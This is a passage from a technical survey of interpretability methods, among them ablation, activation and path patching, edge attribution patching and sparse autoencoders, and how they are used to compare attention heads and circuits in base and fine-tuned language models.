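Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used knockout to find the heads through which Qwen3 models read one part of the prompt. As a control, they knocked out the same number of randomly chosen heads.

The rescaling can have a large side effect. If a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token, 0.08 to word A and 0.02 to word B, knocking out the first token raises its attention to A to 0.80 and to B to 0.20. The head now copies ten times as much from each word, and this could change the output more than the loss of the first token does.

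### Patching between two prompts

Ablation removes everything a head contributes, including general information about grammar or format. Activation patching isolates the information that distinguishes two prompts. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the first prompt and save its activations, then run it on the second and record the answer, "Rome". They then rerun the second prompt, but replace one activation with its saved value from the first. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt names.

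In studies of circuits, the clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Putting a component's clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting its corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree when either of two heads can supply the answer alone, because restoring either one brings the answer back but corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged.

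A head may affect the output directly or through later heads, and ordinary patching combines these routes. Path patching replaces a head's output only where it enters one chosen later component. Prakash and colleagues score each path by the change in the probability p of the right answer:

score = (p after patching − p before) / p before

If patching lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. The search starts with the heads whose direct paths to the output have the most negative scores, then works backwards to the heads that feed them. Each step also establishes whether the earlier head's output affects the later head's query, which affects where it attends, or its value, which affects what it copies.

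### Estimating every connection at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a connection from component u to component v, let zᵤ be the output of u on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one. The estimate is

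score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. The formula multiplies the size of the change by the slope of the loss, so it is accurate only while the loss is close to a straight line. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between these estimates and exact patching (an R² of 0.27). Still, on average over three tasks, EAP recovered known circuits better than an earlier automated method based on exact patching. An estimate can be wrong about the size of effects and still rank the important connections near the top.

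EAP fails badly where the slope is zero. Suppose the loss falls from 1 to 0 as an activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 0. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching in the corrupted value raises the loss by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of 0.

Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

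score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1, …, m

In this formula, z and z′ without subscripts are the embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. If the activation in the example changes linearly with the embeddings, its values at the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is −1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the average slope is −0.4 and the score is −2 × −0.4 = 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

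Activations move by different amounts from step to step, so *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved in that step. When the search was repeated on different samples of prompts, the circuits found by this method, CEAP, overlapped with one another at least as much as those found by EAP-IG.

It is also possible to check which estimates to trust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component, where the response to the patch is curved. Their reliability score compares that curvature with the estimate itself:

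R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. The estimate is usually accurate if R is near 0, but the error may be as large as the estimate if R is near 1. Zhang and Wang screen all heads with the method that needs less compute, then correct for curvature only in heads with a high R. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

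Researchers often have enough compute for exact patching when they study only attention heads. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models match brackets, used it after approximate methods failed to find circuits that reproduced the model's performance.

### Testing the circuit as a whole

A list of high-scoring heads is only a proposal. To test it, researchers disable everything outside the proposed circuit and compute its faithfulness. The simplest version divides the circuit's score by the full model's:

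faithfulness = F(circuit) / F(model)

Hanna and colleagues also subtract the score b′ that the model gets on corrupted prompts:

normalised faithfulness = (F(circuit) − b′) / (F(model) − b′)

If the model scores 0.66, the circuit 0.50 and the corrupted run 0.14, the first formula gives 76% and the second 69%. The first figure is higher because it counts the score the model would get by guessing as part of the circuit's performance.

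Prakash and colleagues compared their circuit with ten random ones that had the same number of heads at each token position. The random circuits were right at most 1% of the time, while guessing among the task's seven boxes would give 14%, so disabling most of the heads had evidently broken the model. This control shows that the choice of heads matters, but it is easy to beat. Replacing a few of the circuit's heads with others from the same layers would be a stricter test of whether the right heads were selected.

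A circuit can be highly faithful even when the model is bad at the task, because it can reproduce poor performance as closely as good performance. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept 5% of the connections in Pythia-1.4B and obtained circuits that were more than 80% faithful on most of their arithmetic tasks, even before fine-tuning, when the model got few answers right.

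Counting the components that two circuits share is not much help either. Hanna and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both overlapped heavily with reference circuits, but those from EAP-IG were more faithful. A missing connection can matter far more than its share of the total. To find out whether a fine-tuned model still uses its base model's circuit, researchers therefore need to run that circuit inside the fine-tuned model as well as compare the two circuits' components.

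### Patching between models

The methods so far explain one model at a time. Cross-model activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues introduced to study how models keep track of objects in boxes, tests the difference between two. Both models read the same text, and researchers replace the output of chosen heads in the base model with the output of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. The recovery ratio gives the share of the improvement that this transfers:

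recovery = (patched score − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

In the boxes task, the base model had an accuracy of 0.66, and two of the fine-tuned models had 0.82. Suppose, for illustration, that patching one group of heads into the base model raises its accuracy to 0.78. The group then recovers 0.12 of the 0.16 improvement, or 75%.

Dividing the patched score by the fine-tuned score instead would give 0.78 / 0.82, or 95%, but the base model scores 80% on that measure without any patching. The recovery ratio avoids this problem but becomes unstable when the improvement is small. A third fine-tuned model in the study scored 0.67 on 500 prompts, only about five more correct answers than the base model. A patch that changed the answers to two or three prompts would seem to recover half the improvement.

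Patching in the other direction, from the base model into the fine-tuned one, tests whether the improvement depends on those heads. Researchers can also patch while a model writes its own answer. Zhu and colleagues had one model generate text while the other read the same tokens, so the exchanged activations always corresponded to the same words.

A vector from one model may not make sense in another. If we renumbered the coordinates of a model's residual stream and rearranged all its weights to match, the model would give the same answers, but a head output patched between the old and new versions would put every number in the wrong place. Two models trained separately from random starting weights differ at least this much. A fine-tuned model, however, starts from the base model's weights, and nothing in training favours renumbering the coordinates. A direction that carried information about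 position before fine-tuning will usually still carry it afterwards. Prakash and colleagues point out that their fine-tuned models could have adopted different directions or scales, but patching improved the base model, which is evidence that they had largely kept the old ones.

The method should work less well after very long training or training at a high learning rate, because the coordinates are more likely to drift. Its results have no clear meaning when the two models have different architectures or starting weights, as a teacher and student in distillation often do. A failed patch is therefore hard to interpret, because the head may be irrelevant, the coordinates may have moved, or the head may work only together with other, unpatched heads.

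The result of patching also depends on which part of the activation researchers replace. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model raised accuracy from 36.3% to only 37.3% when limited to one set of planes, but to 73.0% when limited to a few directions in which the two models differed most. A researcher who patched only the planes might have concluded that the layer held little of the improvement.

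### Where a change takes effect and where training made it

Cross-model activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another, cannot separate changes in a head's own weights from changes in the input it receives from earlier layers. The problem is greater when researchers replace a whole layer's state, as *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does to compare base and preference-trained models. That state includes everything earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so its effect cannot be attributed to that layer's heads.

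In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two by copying a component's weights, rather than its activations, from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. They then measure how far the base model's internal state moves towards the state associated with following the instruction. For an attention head, they copy only the query and output matrices, because in many models several heads share their keys and values.

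When Llama-3.2-3B had to answer entirely in capital letters, activation patching identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mostly MLP neurons in early layers. Disabling the middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. Sun and colleagues conclude that these heads collect and pass on a signal that other components create. The heads may account for somewhat more of the trained change than these results show, because weight patching ignores changes to key and value matrices. Still, the result suggests that the heads with the largest activation-patching effects are not necessarily the ones that training altered.

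### Finding heads that work together

Patching heads one at a time can miss heads that have an effect only together. Suppose a later head attends to the third box only if two earlier heads both point to it. Patching either one alone changes nothing, and testing every pair and larger group would take far too many runs.

Desiderata-based component masking uses optimisation to find groups of heads that carry a particular kind of information. Researchers prepare an original prompt, an alternative prompt and the answer they would expect if the patched heads carried that information. In an example from Prakash and colleagues, the original prompt describes a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and ends with a question about what Box X contains. The alternative describes a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and ends with a different question for each test.

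| Information under test | Box named in the alternative question | Answer if the patched heads carry it |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | B | Cup, the object from the alternative prompt |
| The label of the box | Y | Pot, the object in the original Box Y |
| The object's position | C | Cross, the third object in the original prompt |

Each head then gets a mask value w. If w is 0 the head keeps its original output, and if w is 1 it takes the output from the alternative prompt:

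patched output = (1 − w) × original output + w × alternative output

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once to make the expected answer more likely while patching few heads. The heads that end with w = 1 together carry the information. Because the masks could fit peculiarities of the training prompts, researchers then patch the chosen heads on new prompts. The method can test only hypotheses that researchers have specified in advance. One group of heads in the boxes circuit did not respond strongly to any of the three tests, so Prakash and colleagues had to name it from its attention patterns alone.

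### Effects that don't add up

If patching one group of heads recovers 75% of an improvement and patching another recovers 38%, the total is 113%. These figures can both be correct, because the two groups may supply some of the same missing information, so patching the second adds little once the first is in place. Zhu and colleagues likewise caution against adding up their single-head results in Qwen3, which are also shares of the total change. Zhang and Wang trace the discrepancy to a term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, that is part of the effect of patching heads i and j together but not of patching either one alone. Measuring this term for every pair of heads in a large model takes a great deal of computation.

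The remedy is to patch the whole group together and report the joint effect. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) also measures the interaction between early and late layers. It replaces the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones twice, once with the base model's early layers and once with the fine-tuned early layers. If the replacement improves a score by 0.02 with the base early layers and by 0.10 with the fine-tuned ones, the extra 0.08 depends on combining the early and late changes.

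Heads can also compensate for one another, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that disabling one attention layer can make a later one contribute more. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random and might be expected to train it to compensate for missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation by comparing how much a head directly adds to the logit of the right token with how much the logit falls when the head is removed. If the head adds 2 but the logit falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed this repair, though it was usually incomplete.

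A model can compensate for a disabled head, or repair the damage, without having a spare copy of that head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the effect of disabling GPT-2 small's name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. Two heads that normally push that name's logit down accounted for 39% of the repair, because they pushed it down less when there was less copying to suppress.

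Backup heads can distort a comparison between models because they compensate when the main head is disabled. If fine-tuning strengthened only a backup head, disabling the main head would reduce performance less than before, and the main head would seem less important even though it had not changed. Researchers can guard against this by measuring a head's direct effect as well as the total drop in performance, and by disabling the head together with its likely backups.

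### How much depends on the prompts and settings

The corrupted prompt determines which heads a patching experiment can find. In the boxes task, a corrupted prompt that changes only the objects' names leaves their positions the same. A head that carries only position would then have the same output in both runs and score exactly zero, however much the model relied on it. Researchers can address this by using several kinds of corruption and reporting which heads appear under each.

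Researchers comparing two models should also use the same prompts for both. When testing the base model, Park and colleagues used its style of answer as the clean text and the reasoning model's style as the corrupted text, then reversed the roles for the reasoning model. A head that responds to the reasoning style could therefore appear in one model's circuit but not the other's because of the text, even if training had not changed the head. Scoring both models on the same pairs, in both directions, would show whether the difference came from the text or from training.

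The circuit found also depends on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly drew new samples from the same data and searched for the circuit each time. They compared the results with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. For two circuits of the same size, this means about 28% of the connections in one are missing from the other. A comparison between a base model and a fine-tuned one could therefore show more than a quarter of the connections as new even if training had changed nothing.

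Some of the variation is real. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size, and EAP's estimates varied even more relative to their average. The method's settings can matter more still. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how EAP-IG combined scores across prompts produced a circuit that had an overlap of only 0.09 with a typical circuit from the other settings. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 samples.

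Prompt wording is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each sentence in a grammar task and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Méloux and colleagues found much more agreement after paraphrasing, with an index of about 0.80. However, they did not paraphrase the grammar task, and they averaged over many prompts before choosing each circuit. An average can look stable even when it combines different mechanisms. A practical solution is to analyse each template separately and check whether a claimed change appears in all of them.

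Finally, the cut-off for including a head can create apparent novelty. Park and colleagues keep the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, then simplify the circuit with a threshold of 0.1, and call a head emergent if it appears only in the trained model's circuit. With one connection per head, a head whose score rises from 0.09 to 0.11 would be emergent, while one that rises from 0.15 to 0.90 would not. They therefore also report a continuous measure, based on each head's share I of the total importance:

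change = (I after − I before) / (I after + I before + ε)

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. If the example's scores are treated as shares, the first head's change is 0.10 and the second's is 0.71, which is a more sensible order. However, Park and colleagues discard low-scoring connections before they compute the measure, so the first head's 0.09 would count as 0 and its change would be almost 1, the highest possible value. The measure solves the problem only if researchers calculate it from all the scores. Even then, they need repeated samples from each model to know how large a change could arise by chance.

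## Are the heads that change most the ones that matter?

Testing what depends on a head takes far more work than comparing its attention patterns before and after fine-tuning, which requires only an ordinary run of each model. If the heads that changed most were also the ones that mattered most, researchers could use the comparison instead. Li and colleagues checked this for whole layers and found little correspondence between how much a layer changed and how much it mattered. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than they suggest.

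### Change and importance, layer by layer

Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. The tasks were classifying reviews as positive or negative (Yelp and SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA), and translating English sentences into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba). Each training run used 30,000 examples.

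They measured change by each layer's average KL divergence. To measure importance, they applied edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, to the fine-tuned model. Their corrupted prompts hid the words that expressed the sentiment, the answer within the passage, or the whole English sentence. They kept the 400 connections with the highest scores and added up the scores in each layer.

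When the researchers set everything except these connections to zero, the models kept at least 90% of their performance. When they instead gave the selected components their activations from the corrupted prompts, performance fell by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to an equal number of random components lowered it by 44% to 67%. The selection is clearly better than chance, but changing this many components does a lot of damage even when they are chosen at random.

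Importance was concentrated in a few layers. Li and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 if every layer has an equal share and 0 if one layer has everything. The scores for importance ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. An even split among four layers of a 16-layer model, such as Llama-3.2-1B, would score 0.5. The change in attention was spread more evenly, and the layers where it was largest were mostly not the most important ones.

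Li and colleagues conclude that how much a head changes is only weakly correlated with its causal relevance, but they give no correlation coefficient, so the conclusion rests on comparing charts of the two quantities.

### What the comparison leaves out

Even if the heads that change most are exactly the ones that matter, layer averages can fail to show it. Suppose one head in a layer of 12 has a divergence of 3 and is the only one that matters, while the other 11 each have a divergence of 0.1. The layer's average is 0.34. If every head in another layer has a divergence of 0.5 and none matters, the unimportant layer has the higher average. Li and colleagues computed the divergence of every head before averaging, so they could have compared heads directly, but they report only layer-level results.

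The two measures also cover different components. The KL divergence covers only attention patterns, while a layer's importance includes its MLP block. MLP blocks appeared among the top connections more often than attention heads did, relative to how many of each there are. A layer could therefore rank high in importance because of its MLP block, regardless of how much its heads changed.

A comparison of individual heads would solve both problems, but it would still not show which changes improved the model. EAP finds what the fine-tuned model uses, including everything that the base model already used. A head that copied the right word before training and still copies it afterwards is important but unchanged. To estimate how much a head's change contributed to the change in behaviour, researchers would need something like

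effect of the change ≈ (output after training − output before training) · gradient of the score

EAP multiplies the gradient by the difference between two prompts, not the difference between two models. KL divergence reflects part of the difference between the models but leaves out the gradient. The gradient matters because a large change can affect the score less than a small one. If one head's output moves by 3 where the gradient is 0.1, it adds 0.3 to the score, while a head whose output moves by 0.5 where the gradient is 2 adds 1. Since neither measure combines the gradient with the full difference between the models, a weak match between them doesn't show that the largest changes were irrelevant to the improvement. Patching heads from one model into the other would test that directly.

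Some evidence from individual heads suggests that how strongly a head attends to certain words does not always match how much the head matters, though this evidence comes from one model, not a comparison of two. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis* found heads in EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct, a translation model, that attended strongly to the words that settle an ambiguity.

When *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* held a head's weight on those words at higher or lower values, accuracy did not change significantly, possibly because other heads attend to the same words and compensate. If fine-tuning had created such a head, its attention pattern would have changed a great deal, but testing that head alone would have shown almost no effect on accuracy.

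### The very large divergences in Llama-3.2-1B

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with ordinary settings, so unusually aggressive training doesn't seem to explain why its layer averages were as high as 7 to 10. They made two or three passes through the data at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with 32 examples per update, for a total of about 1,900 to 2,800 updates. Llama-2-7B had the same learning rate and smaller batches, so it received more updates, about 3,750 to 7,500, yet its divergences stayed between about 0 and 1.

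The paper's other measurements also make such large changes in attention hard to believe. An appendix compares the residual stream before and after training using centred kernel alignment, which is 1 if a layer's activations keep the same geometry. In all four models, the largest changes came in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where the similarity was still about 0.7 to 0.9. If nearly every head had attended to different tokens after training, earlier layers would probably have changed more. The calculation may contain an error. A simple first check would be to compare the model with an identical copy, which should give a divergence of exactly zero.

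Even if the values are right, they are a poor basis for ranking layers. If half of the 16 layers had a divergence of 7 and half had 10, the normalised entropy would be 0.99, almost the same as for a perfectly even change. The ranking would depend on fairly small relative differences, and without a second training run it is hard to know whether they would recur.

### Shared components and damage to other tasks

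Importance might still help predict side effects. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one task and tested it on a dissimilar one, such as sentiment followed by translation, using 24 pairs of datasets per model. Training generally lowered the score on the second task. They report that the score fell more when the two tasks shared more of their top 400 connections, with a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2 Small.

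Their table seems to support this only in part. If every listed change is a drop, the correlation is 0.55 in Qwen2-0.5B and 0.26 in Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.06 in GPT-2 Small and −0.28 in Llama-2-7B. Some of the changes may be gains, which would alter the correlations.

The format of the training answers may explain more of the damage to other tasks than shared components do. A model trained to answer with a single label, as in sentiment classification, may stop writing full sentences, whichever components it uses. In Llama-3.2-1B, training on sentiment changed scores on the other tasks by 53% to 99%, while training on question answering or translation changed them by only 2% to 29%. The overlap in components was similar in both cases, mostly between 25% and 35%.

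To test whether the shared components cause the damage, Li and colleagues froze them and trained only the rest of the model on the first task. This raised the second task's score by between 2% and 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, in all nine combinations they report. They tested only Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B.

These are relative gains, and some may start from a very low score. If sentiment training cut a translation score from 50 to 6, a 78% gain would raise it only to about 11. The experiment also doesn't compare these results with freezing an equal number of random components. Freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it, which could by itself reduce the damage. The paper also doesn't report how well the partly frozen models learned the first task. If they learned it less well, that alone may explain why they forgot less of the second.

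### Are the important heads induction heads?

Li and colleagues also checked how many of the important heads were induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The overlap was small, and the highest share was in GPT-2 Small on CoQA, where 19 of the 109 important heads (17.4%) were induction heads.

But 109 of the model's 144 heads qualified as important and only 24 were induction heads, so induction heads could not have made up more than 22% of the important ones. Of the 24 induction heads, 19 (79%) were important, but a random choice of 109 heads would include about 18 of them. A cut-off of 400 connections is not very selective in a model this small.

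On the sentiment task SST-2, only two of GPT-2 Small's 80 important heads were induction heads, when about 13 would be expected by chance. This makes sense, because answering a question about a passage often involves copying words from it, while classifying a review does not.

### A small change in activations can hide a large change in features

All of these comparisons assume that the researchers have a good measure of change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the measure. Chopra applied SFT to Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, and compared the residual stream before and after. It appeared almost unchanged when measured by cosine similarity, but very different when analyzed with a sparse autoencoder.

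A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a long list of features. For an activation x, it computes

feature values: z = f(W_enc (x − b) + c)

reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here b and c are learned constants, and f sets low values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction close to x while keeping most feature values at zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as Python code or apologies. Chopra used autoencoders that Google had trained on the original model. The largest describes activations of 1,152 numbers with 262,144 features.

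The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and WildJailbreak contains harmful requests that the model should refuse.

| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
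| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The two measures can differ this much because a large component common to all activations can dominate their cosine similarity. If an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), the similarity is 0.99. An autoencoder can subtract the constant 10 using b and assign one feature to each of the other two numbers. The feature values then change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. Even at a cosine of 0.96, the difference between two vectors of equal length is 28% as long as either one.

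The autoencoder can exaggerate change too. In the autoencoders Chopra used, a feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the input falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the feature value drops from 1.01 to 0. The study lacks a control that changes the activations randomly by the same amount as training did. If that also lowered the feature similarity to about 0.56, the result would reflect the autoencoder's sensitivity more than anything specific to fine-tuning.

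Chopra also shifted the original model's activations along the main directions of change and recorded which features switched on or off. Code-related features made up four of the ten at layer 22 for MultiNLI (40%) and five of the 20 for GSM8K (25%), although neither task involves programming. These counts are small because the analysis kept only the ten most affected features for each unusually disruptive direction.

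The same limit undermines Chopra's claim that safety training affected early layers more than other training did. Chopra reports 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but these totals mean only that three directions qualified as unusual at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the table, safety training and mathematics training have almost identical feature similarities, and both changed layer 22 much more than layer 7.

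### Can an autoencoder trained on one model describe another?

The evidence so far suggests that an autoencoder trained on a base model usually describes a fine-tuned version reasonably well, even though it learned the base model's features. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) replaced activations in chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B with reconstructions from the base model's autoencoder. The chat models then predicted text about as well as they did with reconstructions from autoencoders trained on the chat models themselves. The method failed on Gemma v1 2B, and on tokens with unusually large activations, such as the one that marks the start of a text.

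*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested base-model autoencoders on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The share of variation that the autoencoders did not explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from ordinary documents to chats, and by another 2–3% when the activations came from the chat model. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning.

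Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were about 13% to 17% of the total. Of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate. On the same tokens, however, the autoencoder's squared error was 30% to 70% as large as the squared difference between the models, so the part of the change it missed could be nearly as large as the change itself.

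The method is also biased toward making new concepts look like old ones used differently. An autoencoder trained only on the base model has no feature for a concept that fine-tuning created, so it either represents the concept as a mixture of old features or leaves it in the error. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studies chat models with crosscoders, which avoid this particular problem by learning one list of features from both models.

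These measurements also don't isolate the effects of attention heads. Chopra applied the autoencoders to the residual stream, which contains the summed output of every earlier head and MLP block, so a changed feature at layer 22 could come from any of them.

### What the size of a change can tell a researcher

The firmest inference is about heads whose output doesn't change. If a head's output on the same text is identical in the original and fine-tuned models, patching it from one into the other has no effect, so that head carries none of the difference in behaviour on that text. Later components may still use its output more after fine-tuning. An unchanged attention pattern doesn't support the same inference, because the head's value vectors may differ.

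A large change is harder to interpret, because any training run changes some heads. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity measures can show where two models differ without showing what caused the new behaviour. They call for placebo controls, which separate the effect of interest from changes that any training would cause. For example, to study how a model learned to refuse harmful requests, researchers could train a second copy for just as long on harmless conversations. Heads that change just as much in that copy are poor candidates for explaining refusal.

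Researchers can reasonably start by patching or ablating the heads that change more than in the placebo and more than between two runs with different random seeds. They should also test a random sample of the heads that changed little. Otherwise, they would miss any small change that had a large effect because it was in a sensitive place.

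## Does a fine-tuned model keep its base model's circuits?

Patching or ablating single heads shows which heads a model needs, but most mechanisms involve many heads that pass information to one another. Researchers therefore compare the circuits of base and fine-tuned models to find out whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms. Two of the main comparisons reached opposite conclusions. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B tracked objects with largely the same heads as the base model, and that those heads did the same jobs better. In a 2025 study of arithmetic, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning reorganised the connections between components so much that they described the result as a new circuit.

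Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the choice of task. Earlier studies used tasks the base model could already do, while theirs used tasks it mostly failed. This may partly explain the difference, but the studies also counted different things.

### Tracking objects in boxes

In the boxes task, each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with an incomplete sentence such as "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the final sentence, so an induction head alone can't produce the answer.

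The base model's circuit has 72 entries, each a single head at one token position. Some heads appear at more than one position, so the circuit uses 67 of the model's 1,024 heads. These heads form four groups.

| Group | Entries | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The box's label in the list | Collect information from that part of the list |
| Position detectors | 20 | The box's label in the final sentence | Pick up the position of the right object |
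| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | Bring the position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | Attend to the right object and copy it |

For the question about Box F, the structure readers gather information at the first "F" about the words around it. The position detectors copy this information to the second "F", and the position transmitters copy it from there to the last token, both by V-composition. There it enters the queries of the value fetchers by Q-composition, and the value fetchers attend to "apple" and raise its logit.

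None of the three fine-tuned models was trained on boxes. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user-shared conversations, and Goat-7B on arithmetic problems using LoRA. FLoat-7B was fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems, but with all its weights trainable. Prakash and colleagues disabled every head outside the base model's circuit and measured each model's accuracy.

| Model | All heads | Base model's circuit only | Faithfulness |
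|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The researchers also tested what information each group carried and found that its role was the same in all four models, although the value fetchers retrieved the right object more reliably after fine-tuning. They then patched head outputs from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B into the base model. Patching the value fetchers alone raised the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and patching the position transmitters also improved it substantially. However, the value fetchers are the last step of the circuit, so their gain may come from changes that training made earlier in the model.

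### How much of the gain comes from the original heads?

Goat-7B's faithfulness of 0.89 mostly reflects what the base model could already do, so the improvement over the base model is more informative. The circuit's accuracy rose from 0.66 in the base model to 0.73 in Goat-7B, which is 44% of the full model's gain of 0.16. The share is 38% in FLoat-7B. The original heads improved, but more than half of each model's gain depends on other heads.

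Prakash and colleagues therefore searched for a circuit in each arithmetic-trained model from scratch, and both times found one with 175 entries. Goat-7B's circuit contains 54 of the original 72. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit. But the circuits' sizes partly depend on the search, which kept the 90 highest-scoring entries in the base model and 200 in each fine-tuned model before removing those that contributed little. If they had started from 200 in the base model, they might have found a larger circuit there too.

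A result in the paper's appendix supports this suspicion. Prakash and colleagues also ran Goat-7B's circuit inside the base model, where it did better than the whole base model.

| Heads left running | Accuracy in Llama-7B | Accuracy in Goat-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The base model's circuit (72) | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Goat-7B's circuit (175) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| All heads | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Going from the smaller circuit to the larger one raises accuracy by 0.11 in the base model and 0.08 in Goat-7B, so the additional heads were already able to improve accuracy before fine-tuning. The heads outside the larger circuit apparently limited the base model, lowering its accuracy from 0.77 to 0.66, but they do no harm in Goat-7B. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of them are negative heads, which make the right answer less likely.

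On these figures, 0.12 of the 0.16 gain came from removing this interference, and only 0.04 from improvements inside the larger circuit. The split is rough, because disabling some heads changes the inputs of others, and with 500 prompts each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.02. The split can still be consistent with the patching result. If the interfering heads disturb the value fetchers' inputs, replacing the value fetchers' outputs would bypass the disturbance. Fine-tuning may then have improved the model mostly by reducing the effect of heads that researchers would not count as part of the mechanism.

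### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

Nobody knows exactly which abilities a model like Llama-7B had before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by working with models whose abilities they had chosen. They made some with Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, and made others by training small transformers on strings from artificial grammars.

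They say that a model has a capability f if a simple linear readout from one of its layers gives the right result for every input of the relevant kind. The definition doesn't require the model to output that result. Fine-tuning can then leave f in place and add a small transformation g on top of it:

output after fine-tuning = g(f(x))

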